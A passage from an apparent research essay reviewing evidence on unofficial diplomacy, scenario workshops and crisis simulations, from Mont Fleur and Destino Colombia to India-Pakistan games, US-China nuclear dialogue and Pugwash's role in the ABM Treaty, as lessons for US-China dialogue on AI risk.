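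American opinion of China has changed since the 2016 experiment. Abbe cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. By 2026, 27 percent viewed China favourably, up from 14 percent in 2023, but 71 percent still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did. The direction of the effect is also disputed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from both countries, finds that perspective-taking reduces the wish to escalate. It also finds that nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently than perspective-taking did, particularly among people who thought the other side hostile.

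Telling people about the security dilemma doesn't help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about factors that scholars expect to reduce the sense of threat, including trade, nuclear weapons and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced it. A lecture on mutual misperception at the start of a dialogue would probably do no better.

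Results are somewhat better when the subject is a shared problem. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) asked 6,292 American respondents to take the perspective of China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation. The exercise modestly increased support for international cooperation, but only among people with weak ties to a political party. This limits its use for influencing Washington, where strong partisans hold most of the important posts.

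One reason for these disappointing results may be that people try to see the other side's point of view but get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) tested this with 839 Americans on two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated how far the issue threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or loss of money. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from worried people, and compared participants' accuracy with that of random guessing.

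Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. The rest landed within the range less often than random guesses would have, but when they missed, they missed by less. They were evidently trying, but misunderstood what worried people are like. Sharing a political party or ideology mattered less than sharing the belief in the danger, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference.

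Those respondents belonged to the same country and had no reason to deceive each other, so the task is probably harder for rival states. An official who regards loss of control of AI as science fiction will probably misjudge why a foreign scientist fears it, and may mistake the fear for a negotiating tactic. This fits the earlier argument that joint study of a danger can matter more than reassurance about motives. It also suggests having participants look at evidence about the hazard before asking them to imagine the other side's fears.

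The way organisers present the meeting also matters. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang, China, decided how much money to send a partner. Those who took the partner's perspective sent more when the task was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In another experiment, American respondents wanted to calm tensions in the South China Sea but assumed that ordinary Chinese people wanted to escalate. Respondents who felt more similar to Chinese people assumed that the Chinese shared their preference.

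Abbe reports a simulated arms race with Canadian participants in which understanding and compassion also had opposite effects. Pairs in which both players were good at seeing the other's perspective earned more together and ended more peacefully, while pairs in which both were high in empathy ended less peacefully. A facilitator might therefore do better to ask a delegation what the other side expects to happen next than how the other side feels.

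Survey respondents in these experiments spend only a few minutes imagining a rival, whereas participants in Kelman's workshop can check their guesses by asking their rivals, who can correct them. Abbe recommends this kind of active questioning, which she calls perspective seeking. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on American and Chinese security experts, so it is plausible but unproven that asking works better than imagining.

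### How ideas reach negotiators

For a workshop to affect policy, its participants must bring home something officials can use. Fisher and colleagues find that workshops have given negotiators maps, draft ideas, a sense of where the other side might be flexible, and people who already know their counterparts. Most of this evidence comes from studies of single cases, often successful ones, and few people write histories of dialogues that achieved nothing.

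Esra Cuhadar, who co-wrote the review, made a more careful comparison of four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian processes, on water and on Jerusalem. Water is a technical subject, since engineers can estimate how much each side needs, while Jerusalem is a holy city that both sides claim as their capital. All four processes belonged to the same conflict and used a similar method, so neither the conflict nor the method can explain why some influenced the official talks more than others.

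Cuhadar found two main obstacles. Sometimes ideas reached only one of the two governments, which hampered the process even when participants were close to their leaders. A negotiator who has never heard of a jointly written proposal will take it for the other side's opening bid. In other cases, leaders knew about the ideas but would not push for them. Mediators helped a good deal, because American and other officials who knew what the workshops had produced could bring it into the formal talks themselves.

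Even a complete proposal can fail if no leader is willing to act on it. In 2003 prominent Israelis and Palestinians who did not represent their governments wrote the Geneva Accord, a full plan for a two-state settlement. They went further than participants in a problem-solving workshop are expected to go, but neither government adopted the plan.

Fisher and colleagues cite David Capie's work on Southeast Asia, which found that governments are most likely to take up outside ideas in periods of change, when leaders are looking for new ones. Participants in a dialogue may therefore have to keep a proposal ready for years, and someone who evaluates the dialogue before such a period will find no influence on governments.

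In 2010, Tobias Böhmelt statistically compared many attempts by third parties to resolve conflicts. Official mediation did better than unofficial efforts alone, and combining the two did better still. These differences could arise because mediators choose where to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy disputes end in a settlement half the time and hard ones a tenth of the time, with or without mediation. If 80 of every 100 purely unofficial efforts go to hard disputes, 18 will end in a settlement. If 80 of every 100 combined efforts go to easy disputes, 42 will. Combined efforts would then look more than twice as effective, although neither kind had any effect.

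A statistician can adjust for features that make a dispute difficult to resolve, such as its length or death toll, but will find it much harder to adjust for whether two leaders have privately decided to make peace.

Kaye studied dialogues on regional security in the Middle East and South Asia, most of which never aimed at a peace agreement. Outsiders, usually Western, had started them, and participants often saw proposed confidence-building measures as a foreign import from the Cold War. Such measures include announcing military exercises in advance so that a neighbour doesn't mistake them for an attack. An idea that participants have adapted to local conditions is easier to defend at home than one that came from Washington.

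Passing this on to governments was harder. Southeast Asia had formal channels for briefing governments on unofficial talks, but neither of the regions Kaye studied did. Participants there relied on personal connections, or wrote articles and hoped that an official would read them. A dialogue's influence could therefore depend on a few friendships with officials, who might lose their posts in an election or reshuffle.

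Kaye's example of France and Germany suggested that rivals can cooperate before they feel warmer towards each other, and there is some experimental support for this. *Managing Nationalism* (Chan and Quek, 2024) tested arguments that the Chinese government uses to restrain anti-foreign feeling among its citizens. The arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens. A workshop organiser who measures only warmth could therefore miss an increase in willingness to cooperate, which matters most for policy.

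### Access against freedom

Kaye found that participants tend to have either influence or independence. Fisher and colleagues, using Herman Kraft's term, call this the *autonomy dilemma*. A serving officer, for example, has instructions to follow, a career to protect and colleagues who will ask why the American or Chinese position sounded soft.

It is hard to choose between officials and independent scholars if officials are less likely to change their minds at a workshop but more likely to influence policy when they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serving official has a 1 in 20 chance of changing their mind and a 1 in 4 chance of then influencing policy, while a scholar's chances are 1 in 4 and 1 in 20. Each has a 1 in 80 chance of doing both. A recently retired official with a 1 in 8 chance at each step would have a slightly better overall chance, 1 in 64. Kelman's preference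 for influential people outside government rests on a similar judgement. But retired officials lose their contacts with time, and one who left after a quarrel may have less influence than the scholar.

Participants who do change may also lose their colleagues' trust. Kelman described a workshop group as an uneasy coalition across conflict lines and thought it should stay uneasy. If the members grew too close, people at home would think they had gone over to the other side, and their ideas would be politically worthless.

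For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 foreign policy professionals in Washington and surveyed nearly 500. These professionals' views on China were more varied than talk of a hawkish consensus suggests. Yet many of them perceived "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher on China, and roughly a quarter of those surveyed noted instances of professional pressure. An American specialist who came back from Beijing with a milder view might keep it to themselves. A Chinese specialist who came back from Washington with a milder view would presumably face at least as much pressure, and a foreign researcher would have little hope of measuring it.

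The Oslo talks of 1993 got round the dilemma by having academics explore freely before officials committed to anything. Two Israeli academics began meeting members of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway in January, with the knowledge of Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister. Israel could disown the academics if the talks leaked. Once they had found that an agreement was possible, the government sent a senior diplomat to take over, and the two sides signed an accord in September. Beilin was a mentor of the kind Kaye describes. Hussein Agha and colleagues, whom Fisher and colleagues cite, consider such a mentor essential.

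Oslo also had leaders who wanted a deal, or were at least willing to consider one. Bringing in officials solved the problem of access, but it would not have helped the Geneva Accord, whose negotiators had plenty of access and no willing government. Officials who joined later also had to trust what the academics told them about the other side, which was easier because they could check it themselves at the next meeting.

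### From citizens and civil wars to great powers

The evidence that officials think differently from ordinary people is weaker than one might expect, which makes it harder to dismiss the survey experiments on that ground. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences. Many gaps in attitudes came from differences in the two groups' basic characteristics and had little to do with elites' expertise in foreign policy. In a separate experiment with members of Israel's parliament, leaders judged a signal's credibility according to their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Officials could therefore be about as likely as anyone else to react badly to perspective-taking.

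The contact studies apply less well, because they mostly measure prejudice, and people can like a foreign colleague while distrusting that colleague's government. In *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, Li and Shi report a parallel survey in which Americans and Chinese viewed each other's people more favorably than each other's country. Contact could widen that gap by improving opinions of the people but not of the state.

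Many workshops have also dealt with a different kind of conflict, a war inside a country where one group controls the government and the other has suffered under it. Americans and Chinese can meet on more equal terms, and few participants in an AI dialogue have lost relatives to the other side. They can also start from a technical problem, as scenario workshops often do, without first dealing with decades of killing. In these respects, a dialogue on AI should be easier than one in Sri Lanka or Jerusalem.

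The US-China case is harder in other respects. Cuhadar found that mediators were important in getting ideas into the official Israeli-Palestinian talks, and the United States could press both sides to consider them. Singapore or Switzerland can host talks between Washington and Beijing, but neither has that kind of influence over them. National power may be another obstacle. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that a sense of belonging to a powerful state makes people rely more on gut feeling and therefore perceive more threats. The evidence includes experiments in the United States and China and a survey of Russian elites. If this is right, officials of the strongest states could be among the hardest people to reassure.

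Governments also make decisions in groups, and groups seem to learn more slowly than individuals. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, either alone or in small groups. The groups started with higher estimates and revised them less when given new information. A participant who changed their mind during a three-day workshop may have to persuade a committee that has an hour for the subject and has already formed an opinion.

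Still, one adviser can matter if the leader listens. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It finds that presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the presidents' own views. Some Soviet scientists who met Americans at unofficial conferences had this kind of access to their country's leaders, but most people who attend dialogues will never have it and must rely on someone who does to read their notes.

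## Scenario workshops and crisis games with opponents at one table

Participants in Kelman's workshops begin with an existing conflict and explain what they fear in it, while scenario workshops and crisis games begin with events that haven't happened. Organisers hope opponents will find such events easier to discuss because they can't yet blame each other for them. The best-known attempt took place in South Africa while the white government was negotiating the end of apartheid.

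### Mont Fleur, South Africa

In 1991 Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai, two professors at the University of the Western Cape, wanted emerging leaders to discuss how South Africa might change. Adam Kahane, who led the team that wrote political and economic scenarios for the oil company Shell, agreed to run the meetings. He describes them in *Transformative Scenario Planning*, an extract from one of his books published in Ethik und Militär.

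The professors, whose university was close to the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition movement, had first planned an opposition answer to scenarios from big companies. Kahane advised them to include people who would challenge the group. They recruited 22 politicians, business people, trade unionists, academics and activists, black and white, including Mosebyane Malatsi of the Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC), a more radical movement that had not given up its armed struggle, and Johann Liebenberg, a white executive of the Chamber of Mines. The participants met for three days at a time at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town, and spoke only for themselves.

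The method lets participants say what they think could happen, but not what should happen or what they expect. The group came up with 30 stories. In Malatsi's story, the Chinese army helped the opposition's forces defeat the government. As he told it, he realised that this could not happen, and the group never mentioned it again. They eventually kept four stories, and Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005) explains whom each one challenged.

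| Scenario | What happens | Who had reason to listen |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The white government refuses to negotiate with its opponents and the crisis goes on | Members of the governing National Party who hoped that a deal with their allies would be enough |
| Lame Duck | A settlement ties the new government's hands so tightly that it can't deal with the country's problems | The National Party, which wanted vetoes in a coalition government |
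| Icarus | A popular new government overspends, and after a few good years the economy crashes | The left, which hoped to end poverty quickly with public money |
| Flight of the Flamingos | The government avoids these mistakes, and everyone rises slowly together | Anyone who doubted that the transition could succeed |

The group published the scenarios in a newspaper in July 1992, made a 30-minute video and presented the results to dozens of organisations. The Icarus scenario attracted the most attention. According to Kahane's *Learning from Experience* (2010), two ANC economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, presented it to the movement's leaders, including Nelson Mandela. The leaders generally believed that an ANC government could simply redistribute money from rich whites to poor blacks. Some objected to Icarus, but Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party, recalled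 the failure of socialist programmes in the Soviet Union and said the leaders should take the scenario seriously.

The ANC won the 1994 election and kept unexpectedly strict control of the budget, an approach it set out as policy in 1996. Manuel became finance minister, and Mboweni later ran the central bank, where he assured bankers that "we are not Icarus". Kahane concludes that Mont Fleur helped avert an economic disaster.

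But the ANC had other reasons to be careful. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Kahane himself says that Icarus prevailed partly because it agreed with the economic consensus of the time. In 1993 South Africa borrowed about $850 million from the International Monetary Fund and promised to restrain its spending. Manuel said in 2000 that there was no "straight line" from Mont Fleur to the government's policies, though he thought a fair amount of them came from it and could still recite the scenarios from memory. He is a better witness than the facilitator because he made the policy, but he had also helped write the scenarios.

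A more direct link between the workshops and Mandela began one evening when Derek Keys, the white government's finance minister, shared part of an economic briefing he had given to the cabinet. Manuel passed a briefing from Keys on to Mandela, who told the journalist Patti Waldmeir that it had frightened him. Mandela decided to break the deadlock in the constitutional negotiations. But what moved him was information about the existing economy, and any meeting where Keys and Manuel talked for an evening could have had the same result.

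Workshop ideas were also unusually easy to put into practice in South Africa, because the opposition participants were about to take power and would not need to persuade anyone else's government. They would also share an economy with their opponents.

### Destino Colombia

Colombians borrowed the method while still at war. Manuel José Carvajal, a businessman, read about Mont Fleur in 1995, and the next year he and the politician Juan Manuel Santos called a large meeting to see who would take part in a similar exercise. A Communist councillor saw a paramilitary leader across the room and asked Santos whether he really expected him to sit down with a man who had tried five times to have him killed. Santos replied that he was inviting the councillor to prevent a sixth attempt. Kahane tells the story in The Systems Thinker's *New Stories Can Generate New Realities*.

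In 1997 the scenario team met three times over four months, for ten days in all, at a farm near Medellín. It included military officers, paramilitaries, landowners, peasants and academics. Four men from two left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, took part by telephone, three from a maximum-security prison and one from exile in Costa Rica. At first the other participants kept well away from the speakerphones, but later they crowded round them during breaks to go on talking.

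They wrote four scenarios. In the first, Colombians did not address their problems and the country fell into chaos. In the second, the government and the guerrillas negotiated a compromise. In the third, "Forward March!", the government set out to crush the guerrillas with the support of a public tired of violence. In the fourth, "In Unity Lies Strength", ordinary people gradually came to respect one another and cooperate.

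The team published its work in all the major newspapers and showed a video on national television, but for years nobody could identify a result. A 2004 report for the United Nations Development Programme called the project "a treasure still to be revealed". The political scientist Angelika Rettberg concluded in 2006 that it had affected the participants themselves more than their professional lives or public policy. The organisers suspected President Samper's administration of links to drug money and excluded it. Carvajal came to think this was a mistake, because the administration then ignored the results.

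Kahane later heard that the project had saved a life. Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander, had stayed up late at the farm drinking and playing the guitar with Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist Party. When Duque's boss sent men to kill Caicedo, Duque argued that he and Caicedo had been on the same team, and the boss called off the murder. If this is true, the workshop created loyalty between two enemies while their organisations carried on fighting.

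In 2012 Santos, by then president, praised the scenarios as prophetic and said his government was carrying out the fourth. It signed a peace agreement with the FARC in 2016. His praise is weak evidence that the workshops influenced him, since he had helped start the project and was speaking at the launch of a book by Kahane. He had also been defence minister during a military campaign that weakened the FARC before the talks, which may better explain why the group agreed to negotiate. The scenarios were also less prophetic than he suggested, because they covered drifting, bargaining, fighting and cooperating, and almost any history of Colombia would have resembled at least one of them.

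Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane in 2007 that he suspected some landowners and business people had chosen "Forward March!" as the best option and proposed it as a blueprint to President Uribe, who took office in 2002 and fought the guerrillas much harder. Mockus could not prove this, but there is a real risk that people who prefer a confrontation will use a well-written scenario as a plan for one.

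### Evidence from people other than the facilitator

Most of what people know about these two projects comes from Kahane or from Reos Partners, a firm that runs such workshops and where he is a partner. He is candid about their limits and says he doesn't really know whether his projects have succeeded. The accounts also differ on simple facts. Reos Partners counts three Mont Fleur workshops and more than 50 presentations, while Kahane mentions a fourth workshop in one place and more than 100 presentations in another.

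Totin, Butler and colleagues studied a more ordinary workshop in *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?* In August 2015, 38 farmers, village leaders, officials and others in Mali spent two days writing scenarios about farming and climate change in 2030. A year later, the researchers interviewed 26 of them. Twenty-four said they had made new contacts or strengthened old ones, 17 had learned from other participants, and 16 had changed something in their daily practice, such as planting trees. Only four showed a better understanding of how the region's problems were connected. The researchers found no effect on policy, perhaps partly because no national officials had attended.

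Even the individual changes are uncertain, because the study had no comparison group and other projects in the district were already promoting some of the same practices, such as recycling household waste. One result resembles what peacemakers hope for. A village leader and an agricultural officer who had quarrelled over a piece of land became close during the two days and settled the dispute, although the workshop was about something else.

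Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, cite a review that found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two of 23 participatory scenario projects. Some of the others may have had lasting effects that nobody checked for. Cairns and Wright also question Mont Fleur's long-term benefit, citing South Africa's worsening corruption ranking and low place in a world happiness report. This test is unfair, because the scenarios could have improved economic policy in the 1990s even if later leaders governed badly.

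The experimental evidence is clearer on a narrower question, whether scenario planning improves a person's judgement. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that it reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone presents the same facts in another way, and improved the quality of decisions. This could help an official decide whether a rival's malfunctioning system is an accident or an attack. But they studied business strategy, and their participants did not have to write scenarios with an enemy.

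Stories can also distort judgement. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman split 115 professional forecasters into two groups. One estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year, and the other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. A scenario that explains step by step how a rival might attack could mislead experts in the same way, which is one reason to write several and compare them.

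### Indians and Pakistanis in an invented war

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, held a crisis game with Indians and Pakistanis in Colombo in March 2013, according to the Center on Contemporary Conflict's *South Asia Crisis Simulation Exercise 2.0* (2014). A second followed in Kuala Lumpur in February 2015. American, Indian and Pakistani experts used it to examine questions the first had left open, including how a military crisis might spread by accident between air, sea and land, what would provoke a military response, and how the two countries might de-escalate (Khan, Wueger and colleagues, *South Asian Stability Workshop 2.0*, 2016). The players discussed national strategy and military operations, not the movements of individual units.

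The think tank BASIC held two later simulations in Bahrain in February 2026. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes them move by move. The organisers invented two nuclear-armed states, Yellow, modelled on India, and Purple, modelled on Pakistan, so that participants would think about decisions instead of repeating national positions. The scenario begins on 27 August 2028 with a deadly explosion in Yellow's capital. Two weeks later, Yellow bombs an alleged terrorist camp in Purple.

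The participants then took over as leaders, ministers, diplomats and officers. In each of four rounds, a team could take up to six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions, and the organisers decided the outcomes. Each team's senior operations officer could phone his counterpart on a hotline. The organisers ruled out accidents and rescue by outside powers, and did not reveal which round was the last. Observers sat with both teams, so the record covers what each side intended by a move and how the other side understood it.

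In the first simulation, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow phoned to say its air strike had not been aimed at the Purple state, and Purple's officer replied that Purple would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Purple then struck military bases and command centres. Its leaders considered this a measured response, but Yellow's leaders concluded that Purple wanted to escalate. Each side tended to offer talks after its own attacks and refuse them after the other's. By the fourth round, Purple was not answering the phone and was attacking Yellow's command and surveillance systems.

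The second simulation reversed the roles to test whether playing the other country would increase understanding of it, but this reinforced hostile images. A Pakistani playing one of Yellow's ministers saw an opportunity "once and for all to establish dominance over Purple". Wheeler and colleagues think the players gave the other country the motives they already suspected it of having. Similarly, in the survey experiment, Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after considering the American point of view.

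The fighting also escalated further. Short of time, Yellow struck an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Yellow had not decided to attack Purple's nuclear forces, but Purple believed it had. Purple later moved short-range nuclear weapons forward and used a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics, against a major city. Both sides used the hotline more than in the first simulation, but they still escalated.

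Yet in the last round they agreed to a ceasefire. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the players had begun to fear the crisis more than they feared each other. If so, the ceasefire resembles the earlier worked example, in which a shared danger makes restraint worthwhile even though trust hardly rises. Yellow didn't seem to trust Purple, since it kept its troops on high alert in case Purple broke the ceasefire.

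Two simulations cannot show why one ended in a ceasefire and the other did not, since the teams differed in their roles, their use of the phone and how close they came to nuclear war. The organisers observed the play and held debriefings, which do not show whether participants trusted the other country more, or feared escalation more, after returning home.

The games may also make nuclear escalation look more likely than it is. They began with an air strike, allowed no mediator and put no lives at risk. India and Pakistan had fought a real four-day conflict in May 2025, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* finds less open nuclear signalling in it than in many of their earlier crises. It also finds that both sides managed escalation to some extent, although each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices. The simulations were therefore probably more realistic about misunderstanding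 than about how readily leaders would turn to nuclear weapons.

### Fifteen years of US-China nuclear talks

In the US-China nuclear dialogue, which NTI gives as its example of track 1.5, experts with good access to their governments met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Pacific Forum (2024), which ran much of the series, says that a Pentagon agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, paid almost the whole cost. In *Taking Stock* (2020), Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part in most of the meetings, puts that at about $5 million over 15 years.

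The early meetings consisted of formal papers and questions. Starting in 2009, attendance at the Beijing meetings grew from fewer than 30 people to more than 80, including officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. The organisers also tried small-group sessions and tabletop exercises, and participants in Hawaii sometimes developed scenarios. But they spent most of their time on existing policies, so the series is mainly a test of ordinary dialogue rather than of futures exercises.

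Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who wrote a chapter in Roberts's volume, says that after several rounds the Americans no longer disputed that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, though they still doubted it would survive an extreme crisis. Discussing a possible war over Taiwan also revealed two dangerous beliefs that both sides held. Each thought the other would have to be the one to escalate, and each thought its own threats would be more convincing because it cared more about the outcome.

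These discoveries had little effect on either government. By 2009 the participants had a long list of the two countries' misperceptions, but found that leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them. Chinese experts advised the Communist Party, apparently unanimously, to accept an American invitation to official talks on nuclear stability, but the Party declined. The Americans learned that their assurances about missile defence failed to persuade the Chinese because even a limited defence might stop the few missiles China expected to have left after an American first strike, but Washington did not change its approach.

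On one subject, sharing a fear made matters worse. A state that wants its rival to be cautious may be glad to learn what the rival fears. The Americans said they worried that China kept nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, since an attack on one kind could look like an attack on the other. The Chinese replied that this worry made them more confident that they had been right to keep the missiles together.

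The two sides also disagreed about where trust comes from. The Americans argued that practical cooperation between experts builds confidence that eventually reaches the leaders. The Chinese thought leaders had to establish confidence first, and cited exchanges between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended when a US congressional committee accused China of spying. The history of the dialogue partly supports the Chinese view, because the meetings flourished while relations were fairly stable and declined as relations worsened.

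In 2018 the Chinese organisers postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on a department of the Chinese military. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that some were harassed at American airports. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support in 2019. According to Roberts, the main reason was that China would not agree to official talks. The Americans had warned that they would not accept unofficial talks as a permanent substitute, and decided they had to carry out the threat. Roberts also says that the meetings were producing fewer insights, fewer senior Chinese officers came, and the agency wanted the money for other work.

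Roberts still considers the dialogue a success. He says it corrected misperceptions, helped new officials learn the subject quickly and gave both governments better advice. These are real benefits for $5 million. But some of the knowledge went out of date. In 2008 the Americans heard that Party leaders preferred improving China's weapons to greatly increasing their number. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. That was still far below the American total, but well above what the Americans would have expected from the 2008 explanation.

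### Games without the rival

Many games about a US-China crisis have no Chinese players, so the organisers decide what China does. In a simulation brief from the Hoover Institution (2023), the American secretary of state meets Taiwan's foreign minister, and China's armed forces respond in June 2026 with large exercises around the island. An IIPS tabletop exercise likewise has parts titled "Chinese Provocation and Presidential Absence" and "Chinese Nuclear Posturing". RAND, an American research organisation, has had participants play the US president's senior security advisers during a crisis caused by advanced AI.

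Hoover researchers have also used such a game to study AI in war. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with those of language models playing the same game. The models agreed with the experts on many points but could be more aggressive. Having a model play China would not make up for the absence of Chinese players, because the game could not show whether Chinese leaders would make the same choices.

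One-sided games are still useful. Serving officials can attend without needing permission to meet a rival, and organisers can repeat the game with a different Chinese response each time. Players may discover, for example, that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a malfunctioning system. But they can't learn more about China than the organisers and players already believe. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think.

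The Bahrain simulations illustrate this limit. The player who wanted Yellow to dominate Purple showed how a Pakistani imagined an Indian minister, but if Pakistanis had played both countries, he might have passed for a realistic one. The strike on the air base is a better reason to invite the rival, because the players on each side interpreted it differently and the observers could compare their interpretations.

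### What the future setting adds

Kahane argues that the future is "a more neutral space" because everyone is more equally ignorant of it. The Bahrain simulations are evidence against a strong version of this claim. The organisers set the crisis in 2028 and invented the countries, but participants could still recognise the real ones behind them. Some objected to the opening, in which Yellow attacked first, and both teams were soon blaming each other.

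Discussing the future may make it easier for opponents to take part. When a Colombian guerrilla asked whether his group had to accept a ceasefire before joining the workshops, Kahane said no, because writing scenarios was not a negotiation. But this freedom to meet without preconditions comes mostly from the meeting being unofficial. The Israeli academics who began the Oslo talks had the same freedom, even though they were discussing the present.

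Scenarios also seem to be useful when participants go home. Malatsi presented Icarus to the PAC's leaders as a calamity the ANC would bring about, and added that the PAC would push the ANC into it if necessary. He was criticising his own party's economic policy through a story about what might happen. One of the leaders asked why there was no scenario in which a revolution succeeded. Malatsi said he had tried and couldn't make one convincing, and le Roux recalled that nobody else in the room could either. The party later gave up its arms and stood in the election, and Malatsi thought Mont Fleur had influenced many of these changes, directly or indirectly.

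A participant in a US-China exercise could use a scenario in the same way, to tell colleagues that their own plan ends badly without appearing to take the rival's side. But the PAC case is only one example, and the account comes from the facilitator. No experiment has assigned comparable groups of opponents to either a futures exercise or an ordinary dialogue and then compared their later beliefs or actions.

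Setting an exercise in the future can also draw attention to losses that both sides would share, but only if the organisers choose a future that contains them. Everyone in South Africa stood to lose from the crash in Icarus, whereas "Forward March!" let one side hope to win. A scenario in which one country wins the race to advanced AI would have the same drawback.

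## How Cold War scientists argued the Soviet Union towards limits on missile defence

Supporters of unofficial dialogue often point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against each other's nuclear missiles. American scientists had been urging Soviet colleagues to accept such limits since 1964. The case is a useful test because the Soviet government signed a treaty putting the idea into practice after first rejecting it.

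### Pugwash and the Disarmament Study Group

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought together senior scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and from unaligned countries, to discuss nuclear dangers. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for an end to the arms race. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first one, held in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. Participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments. *Diplomacy Becomes Them* (Christiansen, 2019) found this rule still in use half a century later.

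When the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear strategy. But changing someone's mind on a technical subject takes longer than a large conference allows, so a few Americans organised a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, lists Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, as the group's chairman from 1963, when the Ford Foundation began to fund it. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who also led the Soviet Pugwash delegation, secured Soviet cooperation. The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 for two weeks of off-the-record talks, with missile defence on the agenda.

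### Why a shield can be dangerous

The Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race and make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 warheads and one builds a system that can shoot down 300. The other can no longer be sure of hitting back hard enough to deter an attack. It could build its own defences, but adding 300 warheads is simpler and cheaper, especially if it can fit several on each missile. The first country then adds more warheads in response, and both have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

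Suppose that, in a crisis, a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's 1,000 warheads. Without defences, the remaining 200 would still devastate the attacker, so attacking would make no sense. If the attacker had a defence that could stop 300 warheads, it might escape almost unharmed. If both countries had such a defence, each would know that the side that fired first could survive, and that the other side knew this too.

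The argument goes against common sense, since a missile defence by itself hurts nobody. It was especially hard to accept in a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. The Soviet military also still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and a missile defence would help stop the American missiles that survived. The Soviet Union had already begun building one around Moscow.

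American planners reacted much as the scientists had warned. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes how the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, planned nuclear strikes on the Soviet missile defences around Moscow.

### From refusal to a place on the agenda

In January 1964 Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued for a ban on missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviet delegation opposed it. Millionshchikov later recalled that the Soviets had seen no need to analyse the proposal, because they took for granted that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive missiles. He said they could not have put such an idea to the Soviet public, or even to themselves.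 His remarks appear in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential American record of a later meeting.

Millionshchikov seems to have become more sympathetic by the end of 1964, after several private meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after the change thought these meetings had caused it. They may have overestimated how persuasive their side was, and other accounts of his views differ.

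If he did change his mind, it had no visible effect on the Soviet leadership for some time. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it and, according to McNamara, replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral.

Some Soviet experts no longer agreed with him. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences, and a military official in the same delegation spoke against it. Soviet delegates rarely disagreed with each other in front of foreigners, and political leaders noticed the dispute. In September the United States announced that it would build a "thin" defence of its own, officially against China.

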